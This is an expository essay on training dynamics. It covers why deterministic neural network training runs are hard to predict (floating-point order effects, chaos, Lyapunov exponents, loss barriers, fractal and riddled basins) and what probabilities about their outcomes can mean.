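# Probabilistic forecasts of deterministic but chaotic AI training runs

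## Determinism, chaos and probability in AI training

A neural network is a mathematical function with a very large number of adjustable constants, called weights, and training is the calculation that sets them. A computer starts with a list of weights and repeatedly updates it by a fixed rule. This process is deterministic, so anyone who repeated every operation exactly would get the same network, down to the last digit. People who train networks still assign probabilities to the results. For example, they might give a 30% chance that a new language model will pick up some skill, or that it will misbehave in a situation its developers never tested. Gamblers do the same with dice, although the laws of mechanics determine how a die lands. Philosophers have long debated what such probabilities describe. Training runs are an unusually clean test case for this question because people wrote the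 rules and can, with some trouble, restart the process from exactly the same state.

### Training as a repeated map

The basic rule is gradient descent:

θ(t+1) = θ(t) − η∇L(θ(t))

Here θ(t) is the list of all the weights after t steps. L is the loss, a number measuring how badly the network does on its training data. The gradient ∇L lists the slope of the loss for each weight, and the learning rate η sets how far each step goes downhill. The output of one step is the input of the next, so a run of T steps applies the same function, which mathematicians call a map, T times to the starting weights θ(0).

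A network with a single weight θ and loss L(θ) = (θ² − 1)²/4 illustrates this. The loss has two minima, at θ = −1 and θ = +1, and its slope is θ³ − θ. With a learning rate of η = 0.1, a run that starts at 0.5 moves to 0.5375, then to about 0.576, and continues slowly towards +1. A run that starts at −0.5 takes the same steps in the opposite direction and ends at −1.

In practice, evaluating the loss on all the data at every step would take too much compute, so each step uses a small batch, and the final weights depend on the random order of the batches. *The Butterfly Effect* (2025), a study of how slightly different initial weights affect training, describes a run as the repeated application of a map with a noise term. If the noise is held fixed, the outcome depends only on the initial weights, θ(0).

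The random choices come from a pseudo-random generator, a deterministic program that takes a whole number, the seed, and computes a long series of numbers with no obvious pattern. The training code uses these numbers to draw the initial weights, to shuffle the data, or both. Neighbouring seeds, such as 0 and 1, give unrelated series. Everything else that specifies the training (data, architecture, optimizer, settings) makes up the recipe, and a run is one execution of a recipe from start to finish. If the seed is a 32-bit number, a recipe has at most 4,294,967,296 starting points.

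### Why the same seed can give a different run

According to PyTorch's *Reproducibility* (2026), a documentation page for a widely used training library, a fixed seed yields the same series of random numbers every time a program runs in the same environment, if programmers have removed all other sources of nondeterminism. Addition is the most troublesome of those other sources.

Warden's *Why is it so difficult to retrain neural networks* gives an example of how the order of addition can change the result. In ordinary 32-bit arithmetic, adding 0.00000005, 0.00000005 and 1 in that order gives 1.00000012, but starting with the 1 gives 1. This happens because the numbers that a 32-bit format can represent just above 1 are about 0.00000012 apart. Adding 0.00000005 to 1 gives a result closer to 1 than to the next number up, so the computer rounds it back to 1, and it does the same for the second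 small number. Adding the two small numbers first gives 0.0000001, which is large enough that adding 1 then rounds up to 1.00000012.

Most training happens on graphics processors (GPUs), which split long sums among many cores. In one common method, the atomic add, each core adds its part to a shared total as soon as it finishes. The order in which the cores finish depends on factors such as the contents of the chip's memory cache, so two runs of the same program can add the same numbers in different orders.

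Some GPU computations give exactly the same result every time. Thinking Machines' *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* describes a simple test in which a GPU multiplies the same two matrices a thousand times and the results agree to the last bit. Most operations in a language model don't use atomic adds. The important exception is the backward pass of attention, the mechanism by which a language model relates the words of a text to one another. The backward pass calculates gradients, and *DASH* (2026) explains that one of these is a sum whose parts sit on different processors and are usually combined with an atomic add. *FoldAttention* (2026) found that ordinary attention routines reproduced their results bit for bit on at most 8% of the input shapes tested.

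Shanmugavelu, Taillefumier and colleagues (2024), in *Impacts of floating-point non-associativity on reproducibility for HPC and deep learning applications*, trained a small network that sorts 2,708 scientific papers by subject. They trained it 1,000 times on identical inputs, with one order-dependent operation as the only source of variation. All 1,000 networks ended with different weights, though their losses were similar. A fixed-order version of the operation eliminated the variation but increased training time from 0.18 to 0.48 seconds. These runs were short and the differences were tiny, but longer training can amplify a tiny difference. *Reproducible by Seed?* (2026) cites Summers and Dinneen's finding that changing one bit in the initial weights can lead to a vastly different final model.

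A parallel sum repeats bit for bit only if its order is fixed or its arithmetic does not depend on order (*TurboPairFormer*, 2026). Engineers can meet this condition, but making training reproducible used to slow it considerably. Warden mentions a run that went from 28 minutes to 105 after the change. The slowdown has since shrunk a good deal. With *FoldAttention*'s method, a training step of a billion-weight language model took within 0.5% of the time it took with nondeterministic routines, and three 2,000-step runs from scratch gave identical weights.

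The settings that make a training run repeat exactly on one type of GPU do not make it repeat on another, say from NVIDIA's V100 to its H100, according to *Optimistic Verifiable Training by Controlling Hardware Nondeterminism* (2024). *Verde* (2025) addresses this with a library of operations that keeps the order of arithmetic the same across different hardware. So in a deterministic mode, with the software and the type of chip held constant, the recipe and seed determine the run. On ordinary settings, the run also depends on a long sequence of hardware timings that nobody records.

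### Determinism and chaos

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Determinism* defines a world as deterministic if the way things are at one time fixes, as a matter of natural law, how things go afterward. A training run in deterministic mode is deterministic in a similar sense, with code in place of natural law. In the two-valley example, θ(0) = 0.5 fixes θ(1) = 0.5375 and every later value.

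A deterministic system can still be chaotic. Definitions of chaos vary, but most center on sensitivity to initial conditions, which means that nearly identical starting points lead fairly soon to clearly different states. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy illustrates this with a ball on a frictionless billiard table that has a round obstacle in the middle. Each bounce off the obstacle widens the gap between two almost identical shots, and after several bounces their paths no longer resemble each other.

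The two-valley map also becomes chaotic if the learning rate rises from 0.1 to 2, which makes the update rule θ(t+1) = 3θ(t) − 2θ(t)³. Substituting θ = √2 sin φ and applying the triple-angle identity for sine shows that each step triples the angle φ. Except from a few special starting points, the weight never settles in a valley, and any small gap in φ between two runs triples at every step. After fifteen steps, a gap of one ten-millionth of a radian has grown to 1.4 radians. *Leveraging chaotic transients in the training of artificial neural networks* (2025) shows chaos in another toy version of gradient descent at large learning rates, and *Gradient Descent with Large Step Sizes* (2025) reports that the final loss of a small image classifier depended on its initial weights in a fractal pattern.

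The Lyapunov exponent puts a number on this. Take two starting points a tiny distance δ apart, follow both for K steps, and compare the final distance with the first:

λ = (1/K) ln(final distance / δ)

Strictly, the exponent is the limit of this quantity as δ goes to zero and K goes to infinity. A positive value means that gaps grow exponentially on average, and a negative value means that they shrink. For the chaotic map above, λ = ln 3, or about 1.1. With η = 0.1, the gap between two runs close to the valley at +1 shrinks to about 80% of its size at each step, so λ = ln 0.8, or about −0.22. The sign also affects where training can settle. For gradient descent on random batches, *A Dynamical Systems Perspective on the Analysis of Neural Networks* (2025) gives a theorem that a suitably regular global minimum of the loss is locally stable if its exponent is negative and not if it is positive.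 Real runs end, so in practice the exponent has to be a finite-time one. *Large Language Models as Nonlinear Dynamical Systems* (2026) defines such an exponent for training and also for text generation, where an early error of size δ grows over K steps roughly as δ·exp(λK).

A chaotic training run's future is fixed but hard to work out. Laplace treated being fixed and being predictable as the same thing in 1820, when he imagined an intelligence that knew every force and position in nature and so was uncertain of nothing. The chaotic two-valley map shows how different they can be. One formula, θ(T) = √2 sin(3^T φ), gives the map's whole future from the starting angle φ. But using it for T = 1,000, even just to learn whether the weight will be positive or negative, requires knowing φ to nearly 480 decimal places. A real network has no such formula, and the only sure way to learn what a given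 seed leads to may be to do the training, which is too late for a forecast.

Some results of training can also be predictable even when runs don't repeat exactly. Shanmugavelu and colleagues trained 1,000 networks. The last digits of each network's weights were unpredictable, but the losses of the first few hundred networks would have been enough to estimate the loss of the next one.

A basin of attraction is the set of starting points from which a system ends in the same place. With η = 0.1, every starting weight between 0 and 3 ends at +1 and every one between −3 and 0 ends at −1, so the two intervals belong to different basins. Near the border between them, a small change in the starting weight can change the outcome even without chaos. Runs that start at 0.001 and −0.001, for example, end at +1 and −1 respectively.

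A measure is a rule that assigns a size to sets of starting points, as length does for intervals on a line. A probability measure gives the whole set size 1. Suppose the recipe allows starting weights from −0.7 to 0.3. This range has length 1, and the part in the basin of +1 has length 0.3. Measured by length, 30% of the starting points end at +1 and 70% at −1. These outcomes and their percentages make up the outcome distribution. A measure that favoured points near the right-hand end of the range would give different percentages. The mathematics gives no reason to prefer either measure. Loewer (2001) notes in *Determinism and Chance* that the areas of regions on a tabletop also satisfy the axioms of probability, though nobody thinks they are probabilities.

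### What "a 30% chance" can mean

A 30% chance that a training run has some outcome may mean that the outcome occurs in 30% of repeated runs, for example in 30 of 100 runs of the same recipe with different seeds. This is the frequency interpretation, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Interpretations of Probability* (2002) lists its well-known problems. A coin tossed only once has a frequency of heads of either 0 or 1, whatever its bias, and the same problem arises for a very large model that a company trains only once. The frequency also depends on what counts as a repetition. Repeating a run in deterministic mode with the same seed gives 0% or 100%. Varying the seed may give 30%, and also varying the data slightly may give a different figure.

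Some philosophers define probability as the frequency of an outcome in an endless imaginary series of trials. One objection is that there may be no fact about how such a series would turn out. This is less of a problem for training runs than for coin tosses. With a 32-bit seed and exact arithmetic, the share of the roughly four billion possible seeds that lead to a given outcome is a definite number, even if nobody will ever run them all.

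The same words can instead express a forecaster's degree of belief. A traditional way to define this is through betting: 30% means that the forecaster considers 30 cents a fair price for a ticket that pays a dollar if the outcome occurs. A forecaster's prices should be consistent with each other. Someone who would pay 30 cents for that ticket and 80 cents for one that pays a dollar if the outcome does not occur would spend $1.10 to receive exactly one dollar. But two forecasters can assign 10% and 60% to the same outcome of the same run without either being inconsistent, and a colleague who has already seen the finished model should assign 0% or 100%. Their probabilities for the same run differ because of what each person knows and how they weigh it.

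On a third reading, the 30% is an objective chance, a feature of the physical set-up that doesn't depend on what anyone believes. The standard example is a radium atom's chance of decaying within a year. Theories of what chances are differ widely. Propensity theories treat them as tendencies of a set-up to produce a result. David Lewis's best-system theory treats them as the probabilities in whichever summary of the world's history best balances simplicity, informativeness and fit. Whatever chances are, they should guide belief. Someone who knows that an outcome has a 30% chance, and has no inside information about how things turn out, should be 30% confident in that outcome.

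One cannot tell from observed frequencies whether a process has objective chances. If someone divides a billiard table into quarters and notes every thirty seconds which quarter the ball is in, the record looks random, although the ball follows Newton's laws throughout. Similarly, the results of a thousand training runs would look much the same whether the seeds came from a pseudo-random generator or from radioactive decay.

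If the recipe and seed fix the run, the objective chance of any outcome would seem to be 0 or 1. Lewis and Karl Popper both held that determinism rules out anything in between, and Loewer supplies an argument that neither of them spelled out. In a deterministic world, the initial conditions and the laws together entail all the facts. This leaves no further fact for a probability statement to describe, so the probability can only measure someone's ignorance of the initial conditions. Schaffer reaches the same conclusion in *Deterministic Chance?* with a different argument, that only zeros and ones could play the role that chance plays in relation to belief, possibility, causation and laws.

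Yet these probabilities seem to explain things that ignorance could not. Loewer's example is an ice cube in warm water. Physicists explain the melting by saying that, of all the microscopic arrangements the cup might be in, those that lead to melting are overwhelmingly probable. It is hard to see how that probability could explain anything about the ice if it were only a degree of belief. Training raises the same difficulty. If engineers change a recipe and the share of seeds that produce some bad behaviour drops from 30% to 3%, they have changed something about the recipe, whatever anyone believes about it. Some philosophers, including Loewer, think that chance and determinism can coexist, and *Determinism and chance from a Humean perspective* (2010) points out that coins and dice appear to be both deterministic and chancy.

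In the two-valley example, a run that starts at −0.2 is certain to end at −1, so the 30% cannot describe where that run will end. If it describes anything beyond a forecaster's beliefs, it must describe how the map divides the whole range from −0.7 to 0.3 into two basins. That interpretation also needs a reason to measure the range by length.

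## How small differences grow during training

The two-valley network has a single border between its basins, at zero. Only runs that start very near the border are sensitive to a small change, so a forecaster who knew the starting weight could immediately predict which valley almost every run would end in. But in larger networks, almost any small change to the weights leads to a different trained network if it comes early enough in training, though the new network is usually about as accurate as the old one.

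### From a grid of starting weights to a single bit

In *Back Propagation is Sensitive to Initial Conditions* (1990), Kolen and Pollack mapped how the result of training depends on the starting weights. (Backpropagation is the standard method of calculating the gradient.) Their networks had nine weights and learned exclusive-or, a function of two inputs that gives 1 if exactly one of them is 1. They fixed seven starting weights, varied the other two between −10 and 10, and trained a network from each of the 40,000 points on the resulting grid. The map of training times was intricate in places. They then switched to the simpler function "or" and sorted the trained networks by the signs of their weights, which gave 37 patterns. Neighbouring starting points could lead to different patterns even where the training time varied smoothly. The borders between patterns looked like fractals, and zooming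 in kept revealing new detail, down to a spacing of 0.000016.

These were toy networks. Summers and Dinneen (2021), in *Nondeterminism and Instability in Neural Network Optimization*, tried something similar on a 14-layer image classifier. They trained it on CIFAR-10, a standard collection of 60,000 small pictures in ten classes, with every source of randomness held fixed. They then retrained it after changing one weight in the first layer by one bit, the smallest change that 32-bit arithmetic allows, for example from −0.0066514308 to −0.0066514313.

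After one epoch (one pass through the training data), the accuracies of the two networks differed by 0.18 percentage points. The gap grew to 2.33 points after two epochs and 10.42 after three. It later narrowed, and at the end of training, after 500 epochs, the original network classified 90.0% of the test images correctly and the altered one 90.12%.

Networks with similar accuracy can still give different answers to the same test image. Summers and Dinneen trained 100 networks for each of several sources of randomness and counted how often two networks disagreed. Pairs with different initial weights disagreed on 10.7% of the images, pairs with different data orders on 10.6%, and pairs that differed only through nondeterministic GPU routines on 10.5%. These rates are close, even though a new set of initial weights is a much larger change than a few rounding errors, because anything that alters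 any weight sets off at least as much variation as a one-bit change, and one-bit changes alone produced roughly as much variation as any of these sources. Networks with a single layer were an exception. Their loss has only one valley, and a one-bit change left the course of training almost the same.

Jordan (2023), in *On the Variance of Neural Network Training with Respect to Test Sets*, repeated the test with a slightly larger change, multiplying one randomly chosen weight by 1.001. After 128 epochs, the altered and unaltered networks disagreed on 5.14% of test images, compared with 5.19% for networks trained from different seeds. The two rates were further apart in short training runs, at 7.0 to 7.5% after the one-weight change and about 8.5% between different seeds. The effect of a small change therefore takes time to reach its full size. Changing only the first batch of data, or the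 numerical precision of the first step, had a similar effect.

### Training two copies side by side

These experiments do not show whether the networks end up in different valleys of the loss or only at different places in the same valley. Devin Kwok, Gül Sena Altıntaş, Colin Raffel and David Rolnick designed an experiment for *The Butterfly Effect* to find out which happens and when in training the sensitivity is greatest.

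Researchers trained a 20-layer image classifier on CIFAR-10 up to step t and made a copy. They slightly perturbed one network's weights, then trained both networks to the end with the same batches in the same order, the same random distortions of the images, and deterministic hardware settings. Without the perturbation, the two networks ended up identical, so any final difference had to come from the perturbation. In earlier experiments of this type, other researchers gave the two copies different batches from step t onwards, which makes it hard to separate the growth of an existing difference from the new differences each batch adds.

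To compare the finished networks, the team measured the loss barrier between them. This means moving in a straight line from the weights θ of one network to the weights θ′ of the other and finding the largest rise in loss above a straight line drawn between the losses at the two ends:

barrier = max over α of [ L(αθ + (1 − α)θ′) − αL(θ) − (1 − α)L(θ′) ]

Here α runs from 0 to 1. In the two-valley example, the line from −1 to +1 crosses the ridge at 0, where the loss is 0.25. The loss at both ends is 0, so the barrier is 0.25. Between 0.9 and 1.1, which lie in the same valley, the barrier is 0.

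Two networks can have a barrier between them and still compute the same thing, because swapping two neurons in a layer, along with their connections, changes the weights but not what the network computes. The researchers therefore searched for the reordering of neurons that brought the two sets of weights closest together, but this did not lower the barriers. A better search might have lowered them. They also compared the two networks' internal responses to the same images, using an angle that reordering cannot affect. The angle is 0 for matching responses and π/2 for unrelated ones. Pairs with higher barriers also had larger angles, so the networks probably differed in how they processed images.

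At the start of training, changing a single weight was enough to produce a barrier, even though the change was much smaller than the noise that GPUs add in ordinary operation. Two runs with the same seed on ordinary hardware settings can therefore end in different valleys.

### When the sensitivity fades

The sensitive period was short. The same small perturbations produced much lower barriers when applied 0.5% of the way through training, after about 125 of 25,000 steps. Past the halfway point, a perturbation had to be about 10% as large as the initial weights to produce any barrier.

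In *New Evidence of the Two-Phase Learning Dynamics of Neural Networks*, Zhou, Yang and colleagues (2025) found the same pattern with a perturbation of size 10⁻⁷. In both types of image classifier they trained, a perturbation before a turning point led to barriers and many changed predictions, while a later one had little effect. The turning point came at about step 2,500 for VGG-16 and between steps 100 and 500 for a 20-layer network like the one in *The Butterfly Effect*.

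Summers and Dinneen's results seem to suggest the opposite. They kept runs identical for the first part of training, then switched on one source of randomness. When they waited 50 of the 500 epochs, the final accuracies varied nearly as much as with randomness from the start, and longer delays reduced the variation only gradually. However, they left the randomness on for the rest of training, which is a much stronger disturbance than one small push. They also measured the spread of accuracies, and two networks in the same valley can still give different answers to individual images. Both results can be right, because a late disturbance may change a network's answers without moving it to another valley.

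The training recipe affects how sensitive a run is to small perturbations. Most recipes begin with a warm-up, during which the learning rate rises gradually to its full value. *The Butterfly Effect* found that lengthening the warm-up from 2% to 20% of training lowered the barriers, as did using a wider, shallower network, with 8 layers instead of 20. Doing both lowered them further, but perturbations at the very start still produced barriers. Adam, a popular optimizer that adjusts the step size for each weight separately, raised the barriers. The effect of batch size is unclear because the paper's main text reports that batches four times as large made training more stable, while its appendix reports that larger batches led to higher barriers.

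Developers usually pretrain a language model at length on general text, then fine-tune it on a narrower task. Fine-tuning starts from weights that are no longer random and is generally much less sensitive to small differences than training from scratch. Longer pretraining made fine-tuning more stable still in small image classifiers, but not always in language models. The researchers fine-tuned versions of BERT, an early language model, that had gone through 20,000, 200,000 and 2,000,000 steps of pretraining. On two tasks, deciding whether a passage answers a question and whether one sentence follows from another, the version with the most pretraining had the highest barriers. OLMo, a more recent model with a billion weights, showed a similar trend when fine-tuned on school mathematics problems. The researchers suspect that very long pretraining overfits a model to its original data and makes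 it brittle. They averaged each fine-tuning result over only two runs, so the trend, even more than the explanation, needs further support.

Pretraining may have more than one sensitive period. *Hidden Sensitivity in LLM Pre-training* (2026) reports that sensitivity in language models is concentrated in particular windows of training. At one sensitive checkpoint (a saved state of the model partway through training), a weight perturbation of 10⁻⁵ changed the model's most likely next token, or word fragment, in 35.7% of cases after 200 more steps. It also changed 16.2% of the model's answers on benchmarks. The loss on held-out text stayed close to that of the unperturbed model, so someone watching only the loss would have missed these changes. The figures would be lower at an average checkpoint, but they are a reason not to assume that a large language model is past its sensitive phase just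 because an image classifier would be.

### How learning rate affects the growth of a gap

The formula for gradient descent shows how a small gap between two runs can grow. Subtracting one run's update from the other's gives the new gap: the old gap minus η times the difference between the two gradients. If the runs are close together, that difference is roughly the gap multiplied by the curvature h, the rate at which the slope of the loss changes. So

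new gap ≈ (1 − ηh) × old gap

In a network with many weights, a matrix of curvatures replaces h, and the gap grows or shrinks at different rates in different directions. It grows in any direction where the curvature is negative, as on top of a ridge, because 1 − ηh is then greater than 1. It also grows where the curvature is greater than 2/η, because 1 − ηh is then less than −1. In that case, each step overshoots the bottom of the valley and lands further up the other side.

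Both occur in the two-valley network, where the curvature is h = 3θ² − 1. On the ridge at θ = 0, the curvature is −1, so with a learning rate of 0.1 the gap between two runs grows by 10% per step. At the bottom of a valley, the curvature is 2, so the gap shrinks with a learning rate of 0.1 but triples at each step with a learning rate of 2.

The gap between runs on a ridge stops growing when they leave it. For runs that start at 0.001 and −0.001 with the low learning rate, the gap grows by about 10% per step for the first fifty steps, then more slowly as they settle in opposite valleys. Overshooting can continue for as long as the learning rate stays high. Real networks often train close to the point where overshooting begins. *Dynamical stability and chaos in artificial neural network trajectories along training* (Danovski, Soriano and Lacasa, 2024) describes earlier work in which the largest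 curvature rose during training until it reached about 2/η, across many tasks and architectures. Researchers call this the edge of stability.

### Measuring Lyapunov exponents

Mathematicians can prove results about the Lyapunov exponent near a minimum of the loss. Applying the exponent to the rest of a training run is much harder, according to *A Dynamical Systems Perspective on the Analysis of Neural Networks*, so researchers have mostly estimated it by training networks and measuring how quickly the gaps between them grow.

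Danovski and colleagues used a network with 83 weights that sorts iris flowers into three species. They made five copies of a starting point, shifted every weight in each copy at random by up to 10⁻⁸, and trained the original and the copies. Each step used the full data set, so batches added no randomness. At each step they added up the differences between each copy's weights and the original's. To calculate the exponent, they averaged these distances over the five copies and used only the steps up to the end of the exponential growth. By then the runs were about as far apart as they could get, and including later steps would have pushed the result towards zero. They repeated this for 500 starting points and took the mean of the exponents.

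At a learning rate of 0.01, the distances grew slowly and irregularly, with no exponential phase, even when the researchers shrank the shifts to 10⁻¹⁴. At a learning rate of 1, most starting points showed an exponential phase, with an average exponent of 0.33, or growth of about 39% per step. This figure is probably somewhat too high as an average over all starting points, because the researchers left out the roughly 10% that showed no clear exponential growth. At a learning rate of 5, the loss alternated between nearly regular cycles and irregular bursts, and the network learned little.

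*Leveraging chaotic transients in the training of artificial neural networks* extends the method to a network with about 50,000 weights that reads handwritten digits. The exponent became positive at learning rates between 1 and 10. At 10 it averaged 0.68, so gaps nearly doubled at every step, and in one example this lasted for about 30 steps. A gap that grew at the average rate for 30 steps would become 700 million times larger. The network still learned, and it reached 90% accuracy fastest at a learning rate of about 7.5, where gaps grew exponentially from nearly every starting point.

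In a follow-up paper, *Scalar Representations of Neural Network Training Dynamics*, Jiménez-González, Soriano and Lacasa (2026) compressed the state of the whole network into one number per step. In one example at a learning rate of 10, the exponential growth ended after 24 steps. They also trained one network and 25 slightly perturbed copies at each learning rate. The final states were close together at learning rates below about 7.5 and widely spread at higher ones.

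The researchers took ten starting points and trained 250 perturbed copies of each at a learning rate of 10. They summarised each copy's final weights as a single number, sorted the numbers for each starting point, and measured the spacings between neighbours. The average spacing differed between starting points, but after they divided by it, the ten distributions of spacings were statistically indistinguishable. This is encouraging for forecasting the distribution of outcomes when single runs cannot be forecast, though a network's behaviour might not follow the same pattern as this summary of its weights.

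The exponent also depends on the period over which researchers average. *On the weight dynamics of learning networks* (2024) reports exponents averaged over all of training for sets of 8,000 runs. When the initial weights came from a wide range, the exponents were highly negative. Such an average can be negative even if gaps grew quickly at first, because it includes later steps in which they shrank.

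Exponential growth has been easiest to find in small networks trained on all their data at once with a high, constant learning rate. A learning rate that produces it in one network won't necessarily do so in another, because the growth of the gap between two runs depends on both learning rate and curvature. Ordinary training uses random batches and a learning rate that rises and then falls, so the exponents measured so far are weak evidence of how fast gaps grow under those conditions.

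### Whether training is chaotic

Some of the evidence against calling ordinary training chaotic comes from *The Butterfly Effect*. The researchers tracked the distance between the two copies' weights and the barrier between them throughout training, and neither grew exponentially. The curves were also almost the same for perturbations of very different sizes. If gaps grew at a constant exponential rate throughout training, a perturbation ten times smaller would lead to a gap ten times smaller.

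This does not rule out a short exponential burst at the start. At a rate of 0.68 per step, a perturbation ten times smaller would be only three or four steps behind, which is too short a delay to see on a graph of 25,000 steps. The fine-tuning results fit with fast early growth that soon reaches a limit. In one image classifier, a tiny perturbation near the start of fine-tuning led to a final weight distance of 39.4, and one a thousand times larger led to 40.4. The barrier was zero both times, so the network stayed in the same valley even though its weights were sensitive to the perturbation.

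The strict Lyapunov exponent is also an imperfect fit for training because it describes an endless process, while training stops, usually after a learning rate close to zero has nearly halted all movement. *A Learning Stability Profile for Finite-Dimensional Learning Dynamics* (2025) points out that any gap that grows like a power of time has an exponent of zero in the limit. Such a gap can still become very large. If it grows with the square of the number of steps, for instance, it is a million times larger at step 1,000 than at step 1.

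Complicated borders between outcomes also do not prove that a system is chaotic, as Kolen and Pollack noted about their own maps. For example, a pendulum pushed at regular intervals can settle into either of two final motions without being chaotic, even if the border between the starting points that lead to each is fractal.

Chaos in the strict sense requires exponential separation between nearby runs that continues indefinitely. This does not describe ordinary training, and no experiment could establish it for a process that stops. Small networks at high learning rates do show transient chaos, which is exponential separation for a limited time. There is much broader support for the weaker claim that tiny early differences lead to clearly different trained networks, which several groups have found in networks of different types and sizes at ordinary learning rates.

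Edward Lorenz found sensitivity to initial conditions in a simple model of air currents in 1963, and *Large Language Models as Nonlinear Dynamical Systems* notes that this sensitivity gives weather forecasts a finite horizon however accurate the initial data are. Meteorologists never know the exact state of the atmosphere, and because errors grow exponentially, better measurements extend a forecast only slightly. At an exponential rate of 0.68 per step, measuring the starting state a thousand times more precisely would add only about ten steps. If errors grew with the square of time, the same improvement would make the forecast last about 32 times as long.

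People who train networks, by contrast, can know the starting weights down to the last bit, but to forecast the result they have to rely on other runs that have already finished. For this purpose, Jordan's comparison is more useful than any exponent. The disagreement rates of 5.14% and 5.19% mean that a run that began with only one weight slightly different is hardly a better guide to how a network will classify particular images than a run from a different seed. That would be just as true if the gap between the two nearly identical runs had grown slowly. A forecaster trying to predict individual answers therefore has little to go on except how often each answer occurs across runs of the recipe.

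The forecaster can do better by waiting until the sensitive period is over, when much of what distinguishes this run from others of the same recipe is settled. Training several copies from a saved checkpoint then shows the range of outcomes still open to this run, which may be much narrower than the range for the recipe. How much narrower depends on the checkpoint. If a language model is passing through a sensitive window, copies with almost the same loss may still give different answers a few hundred steps later.

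## Riddled basins and the limits of precision

In the two-valley network, knowing the starting weight ten times more precisely makes the doubtful region around the border ten times smaller. Ly and Gong (2025), in *Fractal basin geometry and the limits to predictability and reproducibility*, propose that in deep networks, every starting point that leads to one solution can lie arbitrarily close to others that lead elsewhere, so extra precision hardly improves a forecast of where a run will end.

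### The uncertainty exponent

To measure how much precision helps, researchers choose many starting points at random, pair each with a slightly shifted copy, and train from both. The uncertainty fraction f(ε) is the share of pairs with a shift of size ε that end in different places. It often follows a power law:

f(ε) ∝ ε^φ

The power φ is called the uncertainty exponent. In the two-valley network with a low learning rate, a pair ends in different valleys only if it straddles zero. The chance of that is proportional to ε, so φ = 1. Halving the uncertainty requires making ε smaller by a factor of 2^(1/φ). This factor is 2 when φ = 1, but about 2^79.4, or 8 × 10²³, when φ = 0.0126.

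The first version of Ly and Gong's paper reported that exponent for a network with four weights. In a 2026 revision, they reran the model at a learning rate of 2.7 and found φ = 0.080, which lowers the factor to about 5,800. Moving from 32-bit to 64-bit numbers increases precision from about 7 significant digits to about 16. With the old exponent, those nine extra digits would have cut the uncertainty by less than a quarter, but with the new one they would cut it by about four fifths.

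Exponents below 1 occur wherever the border between basins is a fractal. In *The End of Classical Determinism*, Sommerer describes a particle that rolls with friction in a landscape shaped like the two-valley loss. With no other force, the border between the basins is a smooth curve and the exponent is 1. A regular push from outside makes the motion chaotic and the border fractal, and the exponent falls to 0.85. Halving the uncertainty then requires about 2.3 times the precision, instead of twice. Sommerer compares such basins to the two sides of a continental divide. In the mountains it can be hard to tell which ocean a stream will reach, but across most of the continent it is clear.

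On a plane, the exponent also equals 2 minus the dimension of the border, which measures how crinkled the border is. A smooth curve has dimension 1, a filled area has dimension 2, and a fractal curve usually falls in between.

### Fractal borders in training

Sohl-Dickstein (2024) mapped the border between runs that converge and runs that diverge in *The boundary of neural network trainability is fractal*. The network had 272 weights in two layers, and each layer had its own learning rate. Every point on the map was a run with a different pair of learning rates but the same starting weights and data. About 50 successive twofold zooms kept revealing new structure, until the limits of 64-bit arithmetic blurred the picture. The border was fractal in all six set-ups, including one with random batches and one in which the average starting weight varied along one axis.

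*Mapping the Edge of Chaos* (2025), which looks for similar borders in the type of network behind most language models, reports that the dimensions Sohl-Dickstein measured ranged from 1.17 to 1.98. These correspond to exponents from 0.83 down to 0.02. At 0.02, halving the uncertainty requires 2⁵⁰, or about 10¹⁵, times more precision. An ordinary fractal border can therefore produce a very low exponent if it is crinkled enough.

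Such borders can arise even in simple models. *Complex fractal trainability boundary can arise from trivial non-convexity* (2024) reports that adding a small ripple to a simple loss is enough to produce one, if the ripple is rough enough to make the loss non-convex. *Gradient Descent with Large Step Sizes* proves several results for a model that learns to make the product of two weights, u and v, equal to a target. With a target of 1 and a loss of (uv − 1)²/2, a run that starts at u = v = 2 converges if the learning rate is below 2/3 and diverges if it is above. At exactly 2/3, both weights alternate between 2 and −2 forever. Near the border between convergence and divergence, a tiny change in the starting weights can change which solution the run reaches. Adding a penalty on large weights makes the border itself fractal, with a dimension of about 1.249. But the same paper proves that with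 this penalty and a low enough learning rate, almost every run goes to the nearest solution.

Forecasting is easy away from borders like these. Sohl-Dickstein chose by hand which regions to map, and points out that some stretches of the border cannot be fractal. If the first layer's learning rate is tiny, for example, only the last layer learns, and training reduces to linear regression. Yet people who tune networks often work near the border, because the best learning rates tend to be close to the edge of instability.

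### How a basin becomes riddled

A basin is riddled if every neighbourhood of every starting point in it, however small, contains a set of positive measure that leads to a different outcome. By contrast, if a basin has an ordinary fractal border, almost every starting point in it has a neighbourhood, perhaps a very small one, in which every point leads to the same outcome.

Ly and Gong's route to riddling begins with symmetry. If two neurons in the same layer have identical incoming and outgoing weights, they also have identical gradients, so gradient descent keeps them identical. The networks with this property form an invariant subspace, a region of weight space that a run cannot leave once it is exactly inside. If a neuron's output changes sign whenever its input does, the networks in which all its weights are zero form another invariant subspace, because those weights stay at zero.

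Three further conditions produce riddling. The motion inside the subspace must settle into chaos, the subspace must attract most nearby runs but repel a few, and the repelled runs must have another attractor to reach. The pull towards the subspace depends on the curvature of the loss across it, which changes as a run moves along the subspace. A run's distance from the subspace can therefore shrink on average and still grow for long stretches.

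A simplified system shows the mechanism. Let x, a number between 0 and 1, be the position along the subspace, and let y be the distance from it. At each step, x doubles and loses its whole-number part. This map is chaotic. In binary, it deletes the first digit after the point, so 0.1011 becomes 0.011. If the deleted digit is 0, y halves, and if it is 1, y grows by 50%. A run escapes to another destination if its y rises above 1.

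A 0 and a 1 together multiply y by 0.75, so almost all runs that don't escape approach the subspace. But 18 ones in a row would raise y from 0.001 to above 1. Counting all the sequences that lead to escape, between one in 1,500 and one in 1,000 runs starting at that distance escape.

If we change the x of a sinking run only after the millionth digit, the original and altered runs stay equally far from the subspace for a million steps. By then y is tiny but not zero, so a long enough series of ones will still carry the altered run out. Every sinking run therefore has escaping runs arbitrarily close to it, which makes the basin riddled. For very small ε, the system's uncertainty exponent is about 0.05, so halving the uncertainty takes about 20 more binary digits, or a million times the precision. A weaker average pull would make the exponent even smaller.

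The basins of Sommerer's particle become riddled in the same way when it can also move sideways in a landscape with mirror-image left and right halves. The mirror line is the invariant subspace, and the particle's motion along it is chaotic. Nearby paths on the line separate at an average exponential rate of 0.135, while the sideways pull is very weak, with a rate of 0.012. The basins of the two valleys then riddle each other everywhere, so any starting point that leads to one valley has points arbitrarily close to it that lead to the other.

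### From four weights to 12,036

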